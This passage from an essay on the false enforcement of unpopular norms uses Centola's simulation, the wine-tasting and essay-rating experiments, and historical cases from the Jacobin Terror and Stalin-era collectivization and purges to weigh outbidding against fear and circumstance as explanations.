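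In this example the doubters only keep quiet. A false consensus is much harder to break if doubters also punish critics of a policy they themselves would be glad to see dropped. Centola and colleagues argue that they do it to look sincere. True believers distrust people who go along with a norm just to be accepted, so those people worry about being found out. Criticizing someone who breaks the norm is an easy way to look like a believer. In a witch hunt, people can show where they stand by accusing a neighbor, and the accused may be able to save themselves only by naming others. The accusations could continue even if nobody in the community believed in witches.

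### How five believers can recruit a thousand enforcers

Centola and colleagues built a computer model to test whether false enforcement could spread through a population that mostly opposed the norm. The model has 1,000 simulated people on a grid, each with eight neighbors. A few are believers, who support the norm with a conviction of 1 and always comply with it. The rest are doubters, who oppose it with convictions between 0 and 0.38.

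To find the pressure on a person, take the number of neighbors who are enforcing the norm, subtract the number who are pressing people to break it, and divide by the total number of neighbors. A doubter complies if

pressure > conviction,

and he also enforces the norm on others if

pressure > conviction + cost of enforcement.

The burden of enforcement is 0.125, equal to the pressure from one neighbor in eight. People who act on their real beliefs, by contrast, enforce them when their conviction, multiplied by the share of their neighbors acting against those beliefs, exceeds this same burden. A believer therefore starts enforcing when more than one of his eight neighbors breaks the norm.

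Take a doubter with three neighbors who are enforcing the norm and none who are resisting it. The pressure on him is 3 ÷ 8, or 0.375. He will comply if his conviction is below 0.375, and he will enforce if it is below 0.375 − 0.125, or 0.25. Because convictions are spread evenly between 0 and 0.38, about two-thirds of doubters would enforce in his place. The same calculation for other numbers of neighbors gives these results:

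| Neighbors enforcing, out of eight | Pressure | Doubters who comply | Doubters who also enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 33% | none |
| 2 | 0.25 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.375 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 0.5 | all | 99% |

Centola and colleagues simulated a population of five believers and 995 doubters, in which everyone began by acting on their own beliefs and nobody enforced anything. When the believers were scattered at random, the pressure to comply did not spread. A doubter with a single believer nearby might comply, but he would never enforce compliance on others, as the first row of the table shows.

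When the five believers were close together, the norm could spread to almost everybody. Some doubters had three believers as neighbors, and most of those doubters began to enforce the norm. Their neighbors then had three enforcers around them, even if few or none of the three believed in the norm. The doubters with the weakest convictions gave in first, and their support helped overcome more stubborn ones. In one typical run, every doubter was enforcing the norm by step 80. By then the believers had stopped enforcing it because they no longer saw anyone to correct.

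The norm still spread when Centola and colleagues added as many opponents with immovable convictions as there were believers. In another version of the model, where people sometimes acted at random, false enforcement could take hold with no believers.

Other changes did stop it. If everyone can see everyone else, five believers produce a pressure of only about 0.005, and no doubter enforces below 0.125. Believers then make little difference until they are about a third of the population. Universal enforcement would still sustain itself once it began, since nobody would want to be the only dissenter, but a small group could not bring it about.

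Ties between distant parts of the grid also hinder the spread of false enforcement. On the original grid, two people who are near each other but not adjacent can share three neighbors, which is enough to carry enforcement from one to the other. If some of those ties lead to faraway people instead, the two may share only one neighbor, which is too few. Rumors and diseases, by contrast, usually travel faster through long-distance ties because one contact can be enough. In this model, long-distance ties also give doubters a more accurate idea of what the population is doing. False enforcement became noticeably weaker once more than 1 percent of the ties led to random places, and it did not spread at all above 10 percent.

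Adding believers can make enforcement less complete. Believers enforce a norm only when they see people breaking it, so those surrounded by other believers relax and leave small groups of dissenters alone. False enforcers, by contrast, press harder as the pressure on them grows. Under some conditions, 500 scattered believers achieved less than five who were close together. But believers in a single cluster did not lose effectiveness as their numbers grew, because those at the edge always had doubters next to them.

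Sincere conversion had a similar effect. Centola and colleagues let doubters become believers after they had enforced the norm for long enough. These converts no longer had anything to hide, so they stopped enforcing, and the pressure on the remaining doubters fell. By step 600 of one run, two-thirds of the population was refusing to comply. This result depends heavily on assuming that converts have weak convictions. If they became as zealous as the original believers, they would enforce whenever they saw more than one neighbor breaking the norm, and the collapse would be less likely.

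The model also assumes that neighbors only pressure one another, but real friends also confide in each other. The sociologist James Kitts studied five vegetarian housing cooperatives where people enforced dietary rules in public and broke them in private. Members overestimated support for the rules. Centola and colleagues acknowledge his finding that close local ties made members' impressions more accurate, because people admitted their lapses to friends. Fear of informers could remove that correction, because a party member who admits doubting the leader gives a friend something to report, which is a more serious risk than the embarrassment of admitting to eating meat.

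The model also doesn't explain why punishment in revolutionary factions gets harsher. People in it either enforce the norm or don't, and the norm never changes, so the model explains only how punishment spreads. Signal inflation could explain the growing harshness, since it pushes nervous doubters toward harsher denunciations. The results on visibility also imply that an open assembly such as the Convention, where deputies could watch one another denounce colleagues, would favor a handful of believers less than a network of small local groups would.

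### Three experiments on false enforcement

The model assumes that people enforce norms they privately reject. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) tested this assumption in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms*, using tasks in which students might worry about looking unsophisticated.

In the first experiment, 52 undergraduates tasted three cups of nonalcoholic wine. Cups A and B held the same wine, and cup C held that wine with vinegar added. On a computer, each student saw preprogrammed ratings presented as those of five other tasters. Four of these tasters praised A and rated B very poorly, even lower than C. The student then rated the wines. Finally, the fifth simulated taster gave A and B the same high rating, which made him the lone dissenter and the only one of the five who was right.

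Of the 51 students whose data survived a computer crash, 27 went along with the group to some extent by rating B below A. Everyone then graded the other tasters' ability. A randomly chosen half believed the group would see their grades, and the rest believed their grades were anonymous. Among the students who had gone along with the group, those who graded anonymously gave the dissenter better marks than the conforming tasters, while those who graded publicly gave the conforming tasters better marks. Students who had not gone along with the group favored the dissenter either way.

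Because students were randomly assigned to grade publicly or anonymously, this is good evidence that an audience changed the grades, but weaker evidence about what individual students believed. Eleven students rated B above A, although the wines were identical and the group had said the opposite, so individual ratings were clearly noisy. Some of the 27 may honestly have preferred A. The groups were also small, with only about 13 of the 27 in each condition.

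Willer and colleagues had first tried a more obvious deception in a pilot with 18 participants. The simulated tasters praised the vinegared wine and criticized one of the good ones. The students did not believe the tasters and rated the good wine higher. Willer and colleagues concluded that false enforcement may require some uncertainty about the truth, at least when the pressure is mild.

In the second experiment, 76 students judged a philosophy essay instead of wine. The essay was attributed to a decorated Harvard professor but came from a deliberately unintelligible article that the physicist Alan Sokal wrote to expose journals willing to publish nonsense. Sixteen students rated it privately, giving it an average of 1.56 on a scale where a C equals 2 and a B equals 3. The others rated it publicly, after four simulated readers had praised it, and gave it an average of 2.73. A final simulated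 reader then criticized the essay.

Once again, the students graded one another either publicly or anonymously. When grading anonymously, those who had praised the essay gave the critic and the other admirers about the same marks. In public, they marked the critic down and the admirers up. Conformists in the wine tasting had favored the dissenter when grading anonymously, so it is more plausible here that the group had partly persuaded the students who praised the essay.

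Students who had given the essay low marks also responded to an audience, favoring the critic more strongly in public than in private. They had already broken with the group, so they had no false praise to cover up. Perhaps people who have taken a side in public want to be seen supporting it. If so, wanting to look consistent may also explain some of the conformists' behavior.

The third experiment tested whether enforcement makes people look sincere. Forty-five students read the same essay and then learned about a person who had praised it in a group discussion. Half learned that this person had also rated the competence of two other participants, giving 8 out of 10 to one who liked the essay and 3 to one who criticized it. The other half learned that the person had given both a 5. The students then guessed what the person had written about the essay in a confidential questionnaire completed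 before the discussion.

The students guessed an average rating of 7.73 out of 10 for the person who had marked the critic down, compared with 6.31 for the person who had treated both alike. They were also less suspicious that the first person was pretending. Students who thought the essay was bad were no more likely to suspect pretense than those who liked it.

False enforcement can therefore convince observers, at least those who have no reason to expect it. Willer and colleagues suggest that it benefits from how often people enforce norms they really believe in. That protection might weaken in a revolution where many loud patriots have already been denounced as traitors. Observers might start to suspect the loudest accusers, and an accuser who wanted to be believed would then have to risk or sacrifice more than criticism requires.

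### From bad marks to death sentences

The participants in these experiments were students who did not know one another, communicated by computer, and had little reason to think they would meet again. They risked some embarrassment if they favored the dissenter and faced no penalty if they marked him down. As far as they knew, the dissenter would receive a low grade.

Terror changes each of these conditions in ways that could make false enforcement more or less common. Fear of death should make people far more willing to enforce a norm they reject, and possibly one they know to be absurd, which the students in the pilot would not even pretend to accept. People who depend on a group for their safety or livelihood should also care more about its opinion than strangers do. But some people will not send an innocent colleague to prison or death to improve their own standing, and an accuser may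 attract enemies or questions about his own past. Willer and colleagues expect false enforcement to become less common the more it harms the enforcer, although an accusation that harms the accuser may also be more convincing. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger, or what share of the denunciations in a real purge came from people who did not believe them.

Willer and colleagues begin their article with the deaths at Jonestown, a settlement in Guyana. In November 1978, Jim Jones told his followers there to commit "revolutionary suicide." One member, Christine Miller, argued against it in front of the congregation. Other members shouted her down, and she died along with more than 900 people. Jones had held rehearsals in which people learned only after drinking that the cups contained no poison, so some may have been unsure what would happen this time. Willer and colleagues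 suggest that Miller's critics may have been hiding their own doubts, but concede that nobody will ever know.

Jonestown has no equivalent of the students' anonymous grades. For a revolution, historians may have secret ballots, diaries, private letters or reports of conversations, which they can compare with what the same people said in public. But a difference between the private and public record is easier to interpret than a match, because people who fear a search may also lie in their diaries.

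## Competition before clubs and assemblies: the Jacobins, 1789–1794

Politicians in revolutionary Paris often argued in front of spectators. The public filled the galleries of each successive parliament, and in October 1791 the Jacobin Club opened its meetings to them too. A deputy who urged caution in parliament during the day could have to defend that position in the evening before a less patient crowd at the club. In *Les discours de la terreur à l'époque révolutionnaire*, Jourdan (2013) cites an earlier study of Robespierre's speeches that found he used more moderate language at the Convention than at the club.

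### Gueniffey's argument

The historian Patrice Gueniffey treats competition for legitimacy as the driving force of the Terror, the repression of 1793 and 1794. His argument begins with the collapse of royal authority, which he dates in *La politique de la Terreur* (Gueniffey, 2000) to between May and September 1788, when the crown imposed a reform of the courts and then had to abandon it. People who disagreed about policy had until then broadly accepted who had the right to decide it, but now anyone's claim to that right could be disputed.

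The word "revolution" made the problem worse because it implied a promise of liberty and happiness without defining either. One speaker could say that the Revolution meant a constitution, another a republic, and a third sharing out property. None could appeal to a text or an institution that everyone recognized, and they had little experience of government to hold them back.

Whoever spoke for the Revolution had a claim to rule, and in Gueniffey's account that was the person with the most radical position. Each competitor therefore had to prove himself more revolutionary than the rest by attacking the Revolution's real or alleged enemies, which is how a contest of speeches became violent. Even the winner was not safe, since in a revolution, as Gueniffey put it in his earlier book, one is always somebody's moderate. *A History of Violence in the French Revolution* (Gueniffey, 2018) argues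 that the rising of 10 August 1792 destroyed the idea of law along with the constitution. Leaders who had taken power by force could not point to any rule that entitled them to keep it, so they had to keep proving that their rivals were false revolutionaries.

Gueniffey's account is weakest on why competition favoured more radical positions. A speaker could also define the Revolution as already achieved, as several leaders tried to do in 1791. Gueniffey replies that moderates never led events, and cites the deputy Antoine Barnave, who admitted as much shortly before his execution, but this describes the pattern without explaining it. Radicals may have had the same advantage as the mock jurors who argued for higher awards. Gueniffey suggests another part of the explanation when he writes that journalists like Jean-Paul Marat and Hébert lost nothing by their words and could gain a great deal.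 A minister who promised cheap bread had to find the grain, but a journalist could accuse him of hoarding it without having to supply any.

Gueniffey's best evidence comes from Adrien Lezay-Marnésia, who published a book on the causes of the Revolution in 1797. Lezay observed that popular parties depended on popularity and that persecuting the other side was the best way to get it. To become more popular than a rival, a politician had to outdo him in violence. The loser then came under suspicion of complicity with the enemy, and to clear himself he "tended to overbid him in severity". Lezay describes two motives, ambition in the man who is ahead and fear in the man who has fallen behind, and the second resembles false enforcement. But he wrote after the Terror, when almost everyone who had taken part in it had reason to plead fear.

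Gueniffey also draws on two earlier historians. Augustin Cochin, who died in the First World War, studied the debating societies that spread across France before 1789. Because members did not have to carry out their proposals, he thought, an opinion succeeded if other members approved of it, whether or not it would work in practice. François Furet revived Cochin's ideas in *Penser la Révolution française* (1978). He argued that once the king had lost power, politicians competed to speak in the name of the people, and language replaced institutions as the source of authority.

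In *Terror, Trauma and the 'Young Marx' Explanation of Jacobin Politics*, Higonnet (2006) struggles to follow Cochin as confidently as Furet did. He also complains that Furet and his disciple Keith Baker took little interest in how ideas spread through French society. That objection applies less to Gueniffey, because his mechanism doesn't depend on everyone having absorbed Rousseau. He says the radicalization was independent of the principles the revolutionaries proclaimed, and he describes the Jacobin Club as a stage where factions fought for legitimacy, and says the club had no fixed doctrine or party discipline.

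### Disagreement as treason

Dan Edelstein, a historian of political thought at Stanford, has tried to explain why revolutionaries so often killed their rivals, when parties in most parliaments compete to look more committed without doing so. His essay *Red Leviathan* concerns revolutions that abandon constitutional forms, as France did in 1793. Such a government cannot justify itself by having won an election under agreed rules, so it has to claim that it is fulfilling the revolution. Its authority then depends on its power to define what the revolution is. An opponent who offers another definition is challenging the government's right to exist, so there can be no loyal opposition, and leaders settle their differences by purge.

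Edelstein (2025), in *Author's Response*, a reply to reviewers of his book *The Revolution to Come*, traces the revolutionaries' intolerance of disagreement to a belief in historical progress. James Madison, a framer of the US Constitution, expected people to disagree for as long as human reason was fallible, while the French philosopher Condorcet attributed disagreement to error, superstition or vice. To those who believe history is moving toward justice, someone must be at fault when justice doesn't arrive. Edelstein adds that revolutionaries began to split in the summer of 1789 and were accusing one another of treachery long before France went to war.

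In Gueniffey's account, the bidding continues because nobody can define the Revolution. Edelstein, by contrast, told Thought Economics that a progressive revolution needs someone to say what counts as revolutionary, and he named Robespierre among the leaders people looked to for direction. The difference matters for the events of 1794 because a person in that position can condemn a rival for going too far as easily as for not going far enough.

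### Forty-five thousand speeches

One part of Gueniffey's argument can be tested by measuring whether other speakers followed those who broke with what others were saying. *Individuals, institutions, and innovation in the debates of the French Revolution* (Barron, Huang and colleagues, 2018) analyzes 44,913 speeches by about a thousand speakers in the National Constituent Assembly, the Revolution's first parliament, which sat from July 1789 to September 1791.

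A computer program sorted the vocabulary of these speeches into 100 topics, meaning groups of words that tend to occur together, and represented each speech as a mixture of topics. Barron and colleagues then calculated how surprising each mixture was, given the speeches just before it. They called the average surprise the speech's novelty. The same calculation for the speeches that came afterward gave its transience, and

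resonance = novelty − transience.

Suppose a debate has been 80 percent about taxes and 20 percent about the church, and a deputy gives a speech with the proportions reversed. The formula for surprise, known as Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplies each topic's new share by the base-2 logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds the results. Here it gives 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 2, or 1.2. If the next speaker returns to the original mixture, the transience is also 1.2 and the resonance is zero. If the next speaker copies the new mixture, the transience is zero and the resonance is 1.2.

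New patterns of speech in the Assembly persisted more than they would have if the debate had simply drifted, at least over periods of up to a few days. Left-wing speakers were 0.07 standard deviations more novel than average, and right-wing speakers were 0.32 standard deviations less novel. Of the 40 most frequent orators, Pétion and Robespierre had the highest resonance, a measure of how much a speaker's new patterns persisted in later speeches. Their resonance was higher than their novelty alone would predict.

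So far this fits Gueniffey's argument, but the right did better than he would suggest. Its speeches repeated familiar patterns, and those patterns persisted more than the speeches' low novelty would predict. The royalist Maury was among the most effective speakers by this measure. Barnave, who by 1791 was trying to end the Revolution, had one of the lowest resonance scores.

Committees met in private, where members had no gallery to impress. From about the end of October 1790, parliament increasingly accepted their proposals with little discussion, and deputies on the left used the committees most. Some of the power to shape laws was therefore moving away from the places where outbidding should have been strongest.

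None of these measures records how extreme a speech was. Théodore Vernier, a specialist in public finance, scored far higher for novelty than Robespierre. Barron and colleagues point out that a speaker could also score well for resonance by raising a subject that everyone else then discussed in order to reject it. The record also stops a year before the Convention met and leaves out the Jacobin Club. To test outbidding directly, someone would have to grade the severity of deputies' proposals in 1793 and 1794 and check whether each was more severe than the last.

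### From the king's flight to his trial

In July 1791 the Assembly had to decide what to do with Louis XVI, who had tried to flee. Barnave, a leader of the left two years earlier, asked the deputies whether they meant to end the Revolution or begin it again. He wanted to keep Louis as king, and most of them agreed. When the Jacobin Club backed a petition to replace the king, nearly all of its deputies left and founded a rival club, the Feuillants. On 17 July the National Guard fired on a crowd that had gathered to sign another petition, killing perhaps 50 people.

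The few deputies who stayed, including Robespierre and Pétion, kept the club's name and hall, and eventually most of its provincial affiliates. In November the voters of Paris elected Pétion mayor. But the moderates had won the argument about the king, their constitution came into force in September, and more deputies in the next parliament joined the Feuillants than the Jacobins. If the factions had simply been competing to take the most radical position, Barnave's side would not have controlled the settlement for most of a year.

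Brissot's group, the Girondins, then demanded war. On 14 January 1792, according to Tackett's *The Crisis of March 1793 and the Origins of the Terror*, the Girondin deputy Élie Guadet vowed to defend the constitution to the death, and the whole Assembly rose and swore the same oath. The campaign for war brought the Girondins popularity and, in March, several ministries. Robespierre was nearly alone in arguing against the war at the Jacobins. His opposition helped him only later, when the war went badly and people blamed those who had wanted it.

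The king's trial is a better example of rivals raising the standard. On 13 November 1792 Louis-Antoine de Saint-Just, a Montagnard aged 25, told the Convention that Louis was an enemy to fight, not a citizen to try. Three weeks later Robespierre said that the people had already judged the king by overthrowing him, and that holding a trial meant admitting he might be innocent. The Convention tried him anyway. Many Girondins then proposed giving voters the final say on his sentence, which let the Montagnards present them as the king's protectors.

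The deputies voted one by one, aloud, from the rostrum. Almost all found Louis guilty, and they rejected a popular vote by about 420 to 280. They sentenced him to death by 387 to 334, with the minority choosing imprisonment, banishment or a conditional death sentence. Two days later they voted 380 to 310 against postponing the execution. Hundreds of deputies had voted for mercy in front of hostile galleries, so fear of looking moderate had not yet silenced the Convention. Voting for death was also dangerous. On 20 January 1793 a former royal guardsman murdered the deputy Michel Le Peletier for having done so.

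The Montagnards gained a public record of how each deputy had voted. In April the Jacobin Club urged its affiliates to demand the recall of every deputy who had supported the popular vote. About 280 deputies had been able to defend that position in January, but by spring it counted as evidence of disloyalty.

### The fall of the Girondins and September 1793

The Girondins attacked before the Montagnards. On 1 April the Convention ended the immunity of deputies suspected of treason, and on 13 April the Girondins persuaded it to send Marat before the Revolutionary Tribunal for inciting violence. The Tribunal acquitted him, and a crowd carried him in triumph. Meanwhile, most of the 48 Paris sections, the city's neighborhood assemblies, had petitioned for the removal of 22 Girondins. On 26 May Robespierre told the Jacobins that the people should rise against corrupt deputies, and the rising followed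 within a week.

Tempers in the Convention were already bad. Gueniffey recounts that Louis Legendre, a former butcher, threatened to stun Jean-Denis Lanjuinais like an ox unless he left the rostrum. Lanjuinais answered that Legendre should first get a decree declaring him an ox. When the Convention gave way to the armed crowd on 2 June, both Lanjuinais and Pétion were on the list of deputies to arrest. In the speeches that Barron and colleagues studied, these two and Robespierre were the most resonant orators, but having set the direction of debate in 1791 did not protect Lanjuinais and Pétion in 1793.

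The rising gave the Montagnards control of the Convention. It also provoked revolts in Bordeaux and Caen and hardened those already under way in Lyon and Marseille, which gave the Montagnards new enemies to denounce. This supports Gueniffey's claim that competition among revolutionaries often produced the emergencies they later used to justify terror.

Further to the left, the radical priest Jacques Roux and his allies then demanded price controls and the death penalty for hoarders. Their opponents called them the Enragés. Bread was scarce, and in the first days of September Paris learned that royalists in Toulon had let in the British fleet. On 5 September a crowd led by officials of the Commune, the city government, entered the Convention and demanded an armed force to seize grain from the countryside. A delegation from the Jacobins asked the deputies to make terror "the order of the day".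 The deputy Jacques-Nicolas Billaud-Varenne supported the petitioners and called for the arrest of suspects.

The Convention agreed to the armed force that day, and by the end of the month it had passed a broad law on suspects and a general limit on prices. Billaud-Varenne and Jean-Marie Collot d'Herbois, another advocate of severity, joined the Committee of Public Safety on 6 September, so their higher bid had won them office almost at once. Roux saw much of his program adopted but gained nothing else, since the authorities arrested him on the day of the demonstration and he killed himself in prison five months later. The sections also lost, because the Convention limited how often they could meet.

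Jourdan agrees with Jean-Clément Martin that the Convention never formally adopted terror, though historians used to say it did so on 5 September. Politicians repeated the slogan for months, and may have done so partly to satisfy the crowd with words. If so, some of the bidding replaced violence, at least for a time.

### The purifying ballots

In late November 1793 the Jacobin Club began to re-examine its members, in what it called a purifying ballot. Each man described from the rostrum what he had done since 1789 and how his wealth had changed. Anyone present could object, and the members then decided whether to keep him. Affiliated clubs across the country did the same.

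The deputy Edmond Dubois-Crancé proposed asking each member what he had done that would get him hanged if the counter-revolution succeeded. This was a stricter test of commitment than asking about beliefs. A man who had voted for the king's death could not expect a pardon from a restored monarchy, so the other members had some reason to trust him even if they doubted his sincerity. The question also favored people who could no longer safely change sides.

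Several of the best-known cases in the ballots depended on what Robespierre said, even though the audience, open accusations and lack of a fixed standard should have made the ballots an ideal setting for a purity spiral. On 3 December members accused Danton of having gone soft, and Robespierre defended him. On 12 December Robespierre attacked Anacharsis Cloots, a rich Prussian baron who had sat in the Convention and campaigned against Christianity, and the club expelled him. Two days later Robespierre spoke up for Desmoulins, who had admitted pitying the Girondins. The club kept the two men accused of moderation and expelled one of its most extreme members. Edelstein's idea of a person who decides what counts as revolutionary fits these cases better than a contest in zeal does.

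### Hébert, Danton and the law of 22 Prairial

By the winter of 1793–94, Hébert was pressing the government for more terror, while Danton and Desmoulins were pressing it for less. Hébert and his allies also wanted harsher treatment of hoarders and an end to Christian worship, and they had supporters in the Commune, the war ministry and the armed force created in September. On 25 December Robespierre told the Convention that the government had to steer between weakness and rashness. In early March 1794 Hébert went to the Cordeliers, another Paris club, and called for an insurrection, but few people responded. He and Cloots were guillotined on 24 March, and Danton and Desmoulins within two weeks.

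A race to the most radical position cannot explain this outcome, because the most radical contender lost first. Gueniffey himself writes that Robespierre had until then avoided moving away from the extremists and "suddenly exposed himself". Gueniffey attributes the change to personal and political motives. Hébert's faction had attacked Robespierre, who believed that society needed religion, and Robespierre used Danton against Hébert and then Hébert against Danton. This is a plausible account of a struggle for power, but it no longer relies on outbidding to explain the outcome.

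The socialist historian Jean Jaurès thought the war explained the deaths. As Higonnet summarizes him, the Revolution in the spring of 1794 was like a huge cannon whose crew could not be allowed to quarrel, and the deaths restored order among them. On this view, rivals on either side would be equally dangerous. The government's next actions fit this explanation. It disbanded the armed force, replaced the leaders of the Commune and closed many of the popular societies in Paris. It would not have needed to destroy its critics' organizations if its aim had been to look more zealous than they did.

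Outbidding may still help to explain why Danton's arrest followed Hébert's execution by only six days. After killing the loudest advocates of terror, the Committee could be accused of leniency, and it could answer by killing the advocates of clemency. Lezay described this motive in politicians who had fallen behind. Billaud-Varenne later said that when he first denounced Danton in the Committee, Robespierre jumped up furiously to object. If that is true, Robespierre gave in to pressure from harsher colleagues. But Billaud-Varenne said it on the day he was helping to overthrow Robespierre, when he had good reason to make him look like Danton's accomplice.

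On 10 June (22 Prairial in the revolutionary calendar), Georges Couthon, Robespierre's ally on the Committee, proposed a new law on political trials. It denied defendants counsel, defined enemies of the people so loosely that almost anyone might qualify, and allowed the Revolutionary Tribunal only two verdicts, acquittal or death. When a deputy asked for time to consider it, Robespierre insisted on an immediate vote. The next day the deputies tried to reserve to the Convention the right to send its own members to trial, but Robespierre and Couthon made them back down.

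Gueniffey believes that Robespierre intended to use the law against opposition in the Convention. The Tribunal had sent about 1,250 people to their deaths in the fourteen months before the law passed, and it sent nearly 1,400 more in the following seven weeks. Robespierre gained very little from the law. He was also pursuing men who had carried terror to excess in the provinces, such as Joseph Fouché, who had overseen mass shootings in Lyon. Fouché, Collot d'Herbois and Billaud-Varenne all helped overthrow him on 27 July. Some of those who overthrew Robespierre had been at least as violent as he was, and they acted because they expected to be his next victims.

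The Convention repealed the law five days later and released many prisoners in August. Such a quick reversal fits poorly with the idea that revolutionary speech could only become more radical. It is easier to understand if many deputies had been hiding their doubts and spoke up once others had.

### War, betrayal and fear

The oldest rival explanation for the Terror is that France was losing a war. Alphonse Aulard, who held the first university chair in the history of the Revolution, regarded the Terror as a rational response to military danger. The events of spring 1793 give his view a good deal of support. Tackett notes that the Convention created the main institutions of the Terror, including the surveillance committees, in only a few weeks in March and early April. During the same weeks, the western region of the Vendée revolted, the northern front nearly collapsed and General Dumouriez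 turned against the Convention.

Furet answered that repression was most intense after the danger had begun to recede. The government had retaken Lyon in October 1793 and Toulon in December, and the law of 22 Prairial was passed while the armies were advancing. They won a decisive victory at Fleurus on 26 June 1794, while executions in Paris were still accelerating. Even Jaurès, who defended the killing of Danton, thought Robespierre may have been wrong to continue the Terror after Fleurus.

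The timing of death sentences fits a civil war better in the country as a whole than in Paris. Donald Greer's 1935 study counted about 16,600 death sentences, more than half of them in the west and only about 2,600 in Paris. The monthly totals were highest in December 1793 and January 1794, just after the army had defeated the main rebel forces. A peak after victory is to be expected in a civil war, because a government can execute rebels in large numbers only once it has caught them. Some of the rise in Paris in June and July occurred because the government had moved political trials there from the provinces.

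Historians often put the death toll of the Terror at 40,000. Gueniffey thinks about 300,000 people may have died if the whole civil war in the west is included, though he calls the figures controversial. If he is right, competition in the clubs was no more than a distant cause of most of the deaths. But civil war cannot explain why the Convention killed Desmoulins, who had not taken up arms against anyone.

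Timothy Tackett attributes the escalation to fear. He relies on deputies' letters from the time, because most of the memoirs that earlier historians used were written decades later. Educated people had rarely explained politics by conspiracy before 1789, and their pamphlets and petitions from that year hardly mention plots. Tackett found that deputies' talk of conspiracy increased sharply from the autumn of 1791 and kept rising in every faction under the Convention.

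The Jacobins had reasons to be afraid. More than 25,000 parish priests had refused an unrestricted oath of loyalty. The king had sworn to uphold the constitution and then left behind a note disowning it. Lafayette, a hero of 1789, deserted to the Austrians in August 1792, and three months later an iron safe in the palace yielded proof that Mirabeau had secretly worked with the court. Nobody could be sure who held power, because clubs, sections and national guard units all competed with the official authorities. In these conditions a sincere patriot might denounce a colleague because he believed the charge, but his denunciation would look the same as a bid for popularity.

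Tackett finds that the obsession with conspiracy grew after the king's flight. War cannot have started it, because France was at peace until April 1792, as Edelstein also stresses. But the flight was a real betrayal, so this timing does not favor pure rivalry over fear as an explanation.

In *Never the Same Again*, Benigno (2017) admires Tackett's research but finds his explanation only partly convincing. He objects that private letters written during a war and a revolution are bound to express anxiety, but mainly he argues that politicians of all sides knowingly used accusations of conspiracy as weapons. He cites Brissot, who denounced a plot in May 1792 to distract attention from the failure of the war he had called for. Marisa Linton's *Choosing Terror* (2013) uses both fear and calculation to explain the leaders' terror against one another. She argues that it grew out of a politics of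 virtue, in which a man had to prove that his motives were pure, had no reliable way to do so, and knew what would happen if he failed.

Gueniffey has moved somewhat toward his critics' position. In 2000 he wrote that rivalry among revolutionaries, not outside opposition or internal obstacles, explained the radicalization, and that this rivalry produced the war rather than resulting from it. Jourdan accused him of contradicting himself by treating terror as both inseparable from every revolution and inherent in the French one from 1789. The two claims are compatible, but the first is hard to defend because some revolutions, such as the American, had no comparable terror. Gueniffey did accept that the process could be restrained, but he thought restraints failed when the parties' aims ruled out compromise, force had replaced law and power had long been vacant. Those conditions are themselves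 circumstances, and a historian who emphasizes civil war could accept all of them.

By 2018 he was writing that circumstances had "played a decisive part too", although he still ranked competition for power above them. He picked out four events: the decree of November 1790 that required the clergy to swear loyalty, the king's flight, the deputies' decision in May 1791 to bar themselves from the next parliament, and the declaration of war. Robespierre had proposed the ban on re-election, which removed him from parliament along with Barnave and other experienced opponents. Revolutionary assemblies had voted for all four except the king's flight.

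## Officials who exceeded their orders: the Bolsheviks, 1929–1938

Soviet officials in the 1930s competed for the trust of their superiors rather than for public approval. Moscow set targets for grain, collective farms and eventually arrests, and regional officials reported their progress. An official who exceeded a target looked more loyal than one who only met it, unless his colleagues had exceeded it by more.

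Officials can also go too far without competing. Suppose a police chief does not know how many arrests Moscow wants and thinks any number between 1,000 and 9,000 is equally likely. If each arrest below what Moscow wants is three times as dangerous for him as each arrest above it, he does best to choose 7,000, which has a 75 percent chance of being enough, even though the middle of the range is 5,000. Competition adds to the excess, because whenever Moscow accepts a high figure from another region, he has to raise his estimate of what it wants.

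### Collectivization

In October 1929 fewer than 8 percent of Soviet peasant households belonged to collective farms. A decree of 5 January 1930 ordered the main grain regions to finish collectivizing between the autumn of 1930 and the spring of 1932. It recommended "socialist competition" in organizing farms and warned officials not to force peasants to join by command. But few peasants wanted to give up their land and animals, so officials could collectivize quickly only by command. Several regions promised to finish within months. By 1 March more than half of all households had joined, at least on paper.

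The campaign against kulaks, as the party called richer peasants, also exceeded its targets. At the end of January the Politburo planned for the political police to execute 60,000 of them or send them to camps, and to deport many more families. By October the police had arrested about 284,000 people and classed about 125,000 of them as kulaks.

On 2 March 1930 Stalin published an article called "Dizzy with Success" in the party newspaper, *Pravda*. He welcomed the news that half of all peasant farms had joined collectives, but blamed local officials for their methods. Some, he wrote, had begun by taking down the village church bells, and officials in parts of Turkestan had tried to overtake the leading regions by threatening to cut off water to peasants who would not join. Peasants took the article as permission to leave, and by the summer only about a quarter of households were still in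 collective farms.

Stalin was describing outbidding, but he also had motives for blaming it. He had himself pressed for a faster timetable than the commission drafting the decree had proposed, and the party had just disgraced Bukharin and his allies for wanting to go slowly. He also needed to end the unrest, as the police recorded more than 6,500 peasant disturbances in March alone. Collectivization resumed within a year, so the officials who had gone too far in February had only moved too early.

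### Expulsions and denunciations in the party

The party periodically re-examined its members. It expelled about 11 percent of them in 1929–30, about 18 percent in 1933–34 and about 9 percent in a check of membership documents in 1935. Common charges were passivity, drunkenness, corruption and hiding something about one's past. The share expelled did not rise steadily, although removing the least zealous members can raise the standard for everyone who remains. In the spring of 1936 *Pravda* warned local organizations against expelling passive members in large numbers.

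According to Jansen and Petrov's *Stalin's Loyal Executioner* (2002), a Central Committee meeting in February and March 1937 made the search for hidden enemies central to party life. Local organizations expelled about 100,000 members that year, most of them in the second half, and expulsion often led to arrest.

The historian Wendy Goldman has studied how accusations spread through Moscow factories. After an arrest, party members met to ask who had recommended the prisoner or worked with him, and why nobody had noticed that he was an enemy. Members who feared these questions wrote statements about their own and other people's connections before anyone else could. Each statement gave the next meeting new names to discuss.

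Oleg Khlevniuk, a Russian historian of Stalin's leadership, thinks such denunciations had little effect on the scale of the killing. In *Top Down vs. Bottom-up* (2015), he quotes Goldman's view that campaigns launched by central leaders became "a chaotic war of each against all," and replies that researchers found denunciations in fewer than 0.5 percent of the case files they studied in the Tomsk region. The NKVD took names from its own card files and from prisoners under torture, and soon had more candidates for arrest than it needed. At the end of 1937 its head, Nikolai Yezhov, asked the regions to report conspiracies that ordinary workers and farmers had helped to expose, and Omsk replied that it had none.

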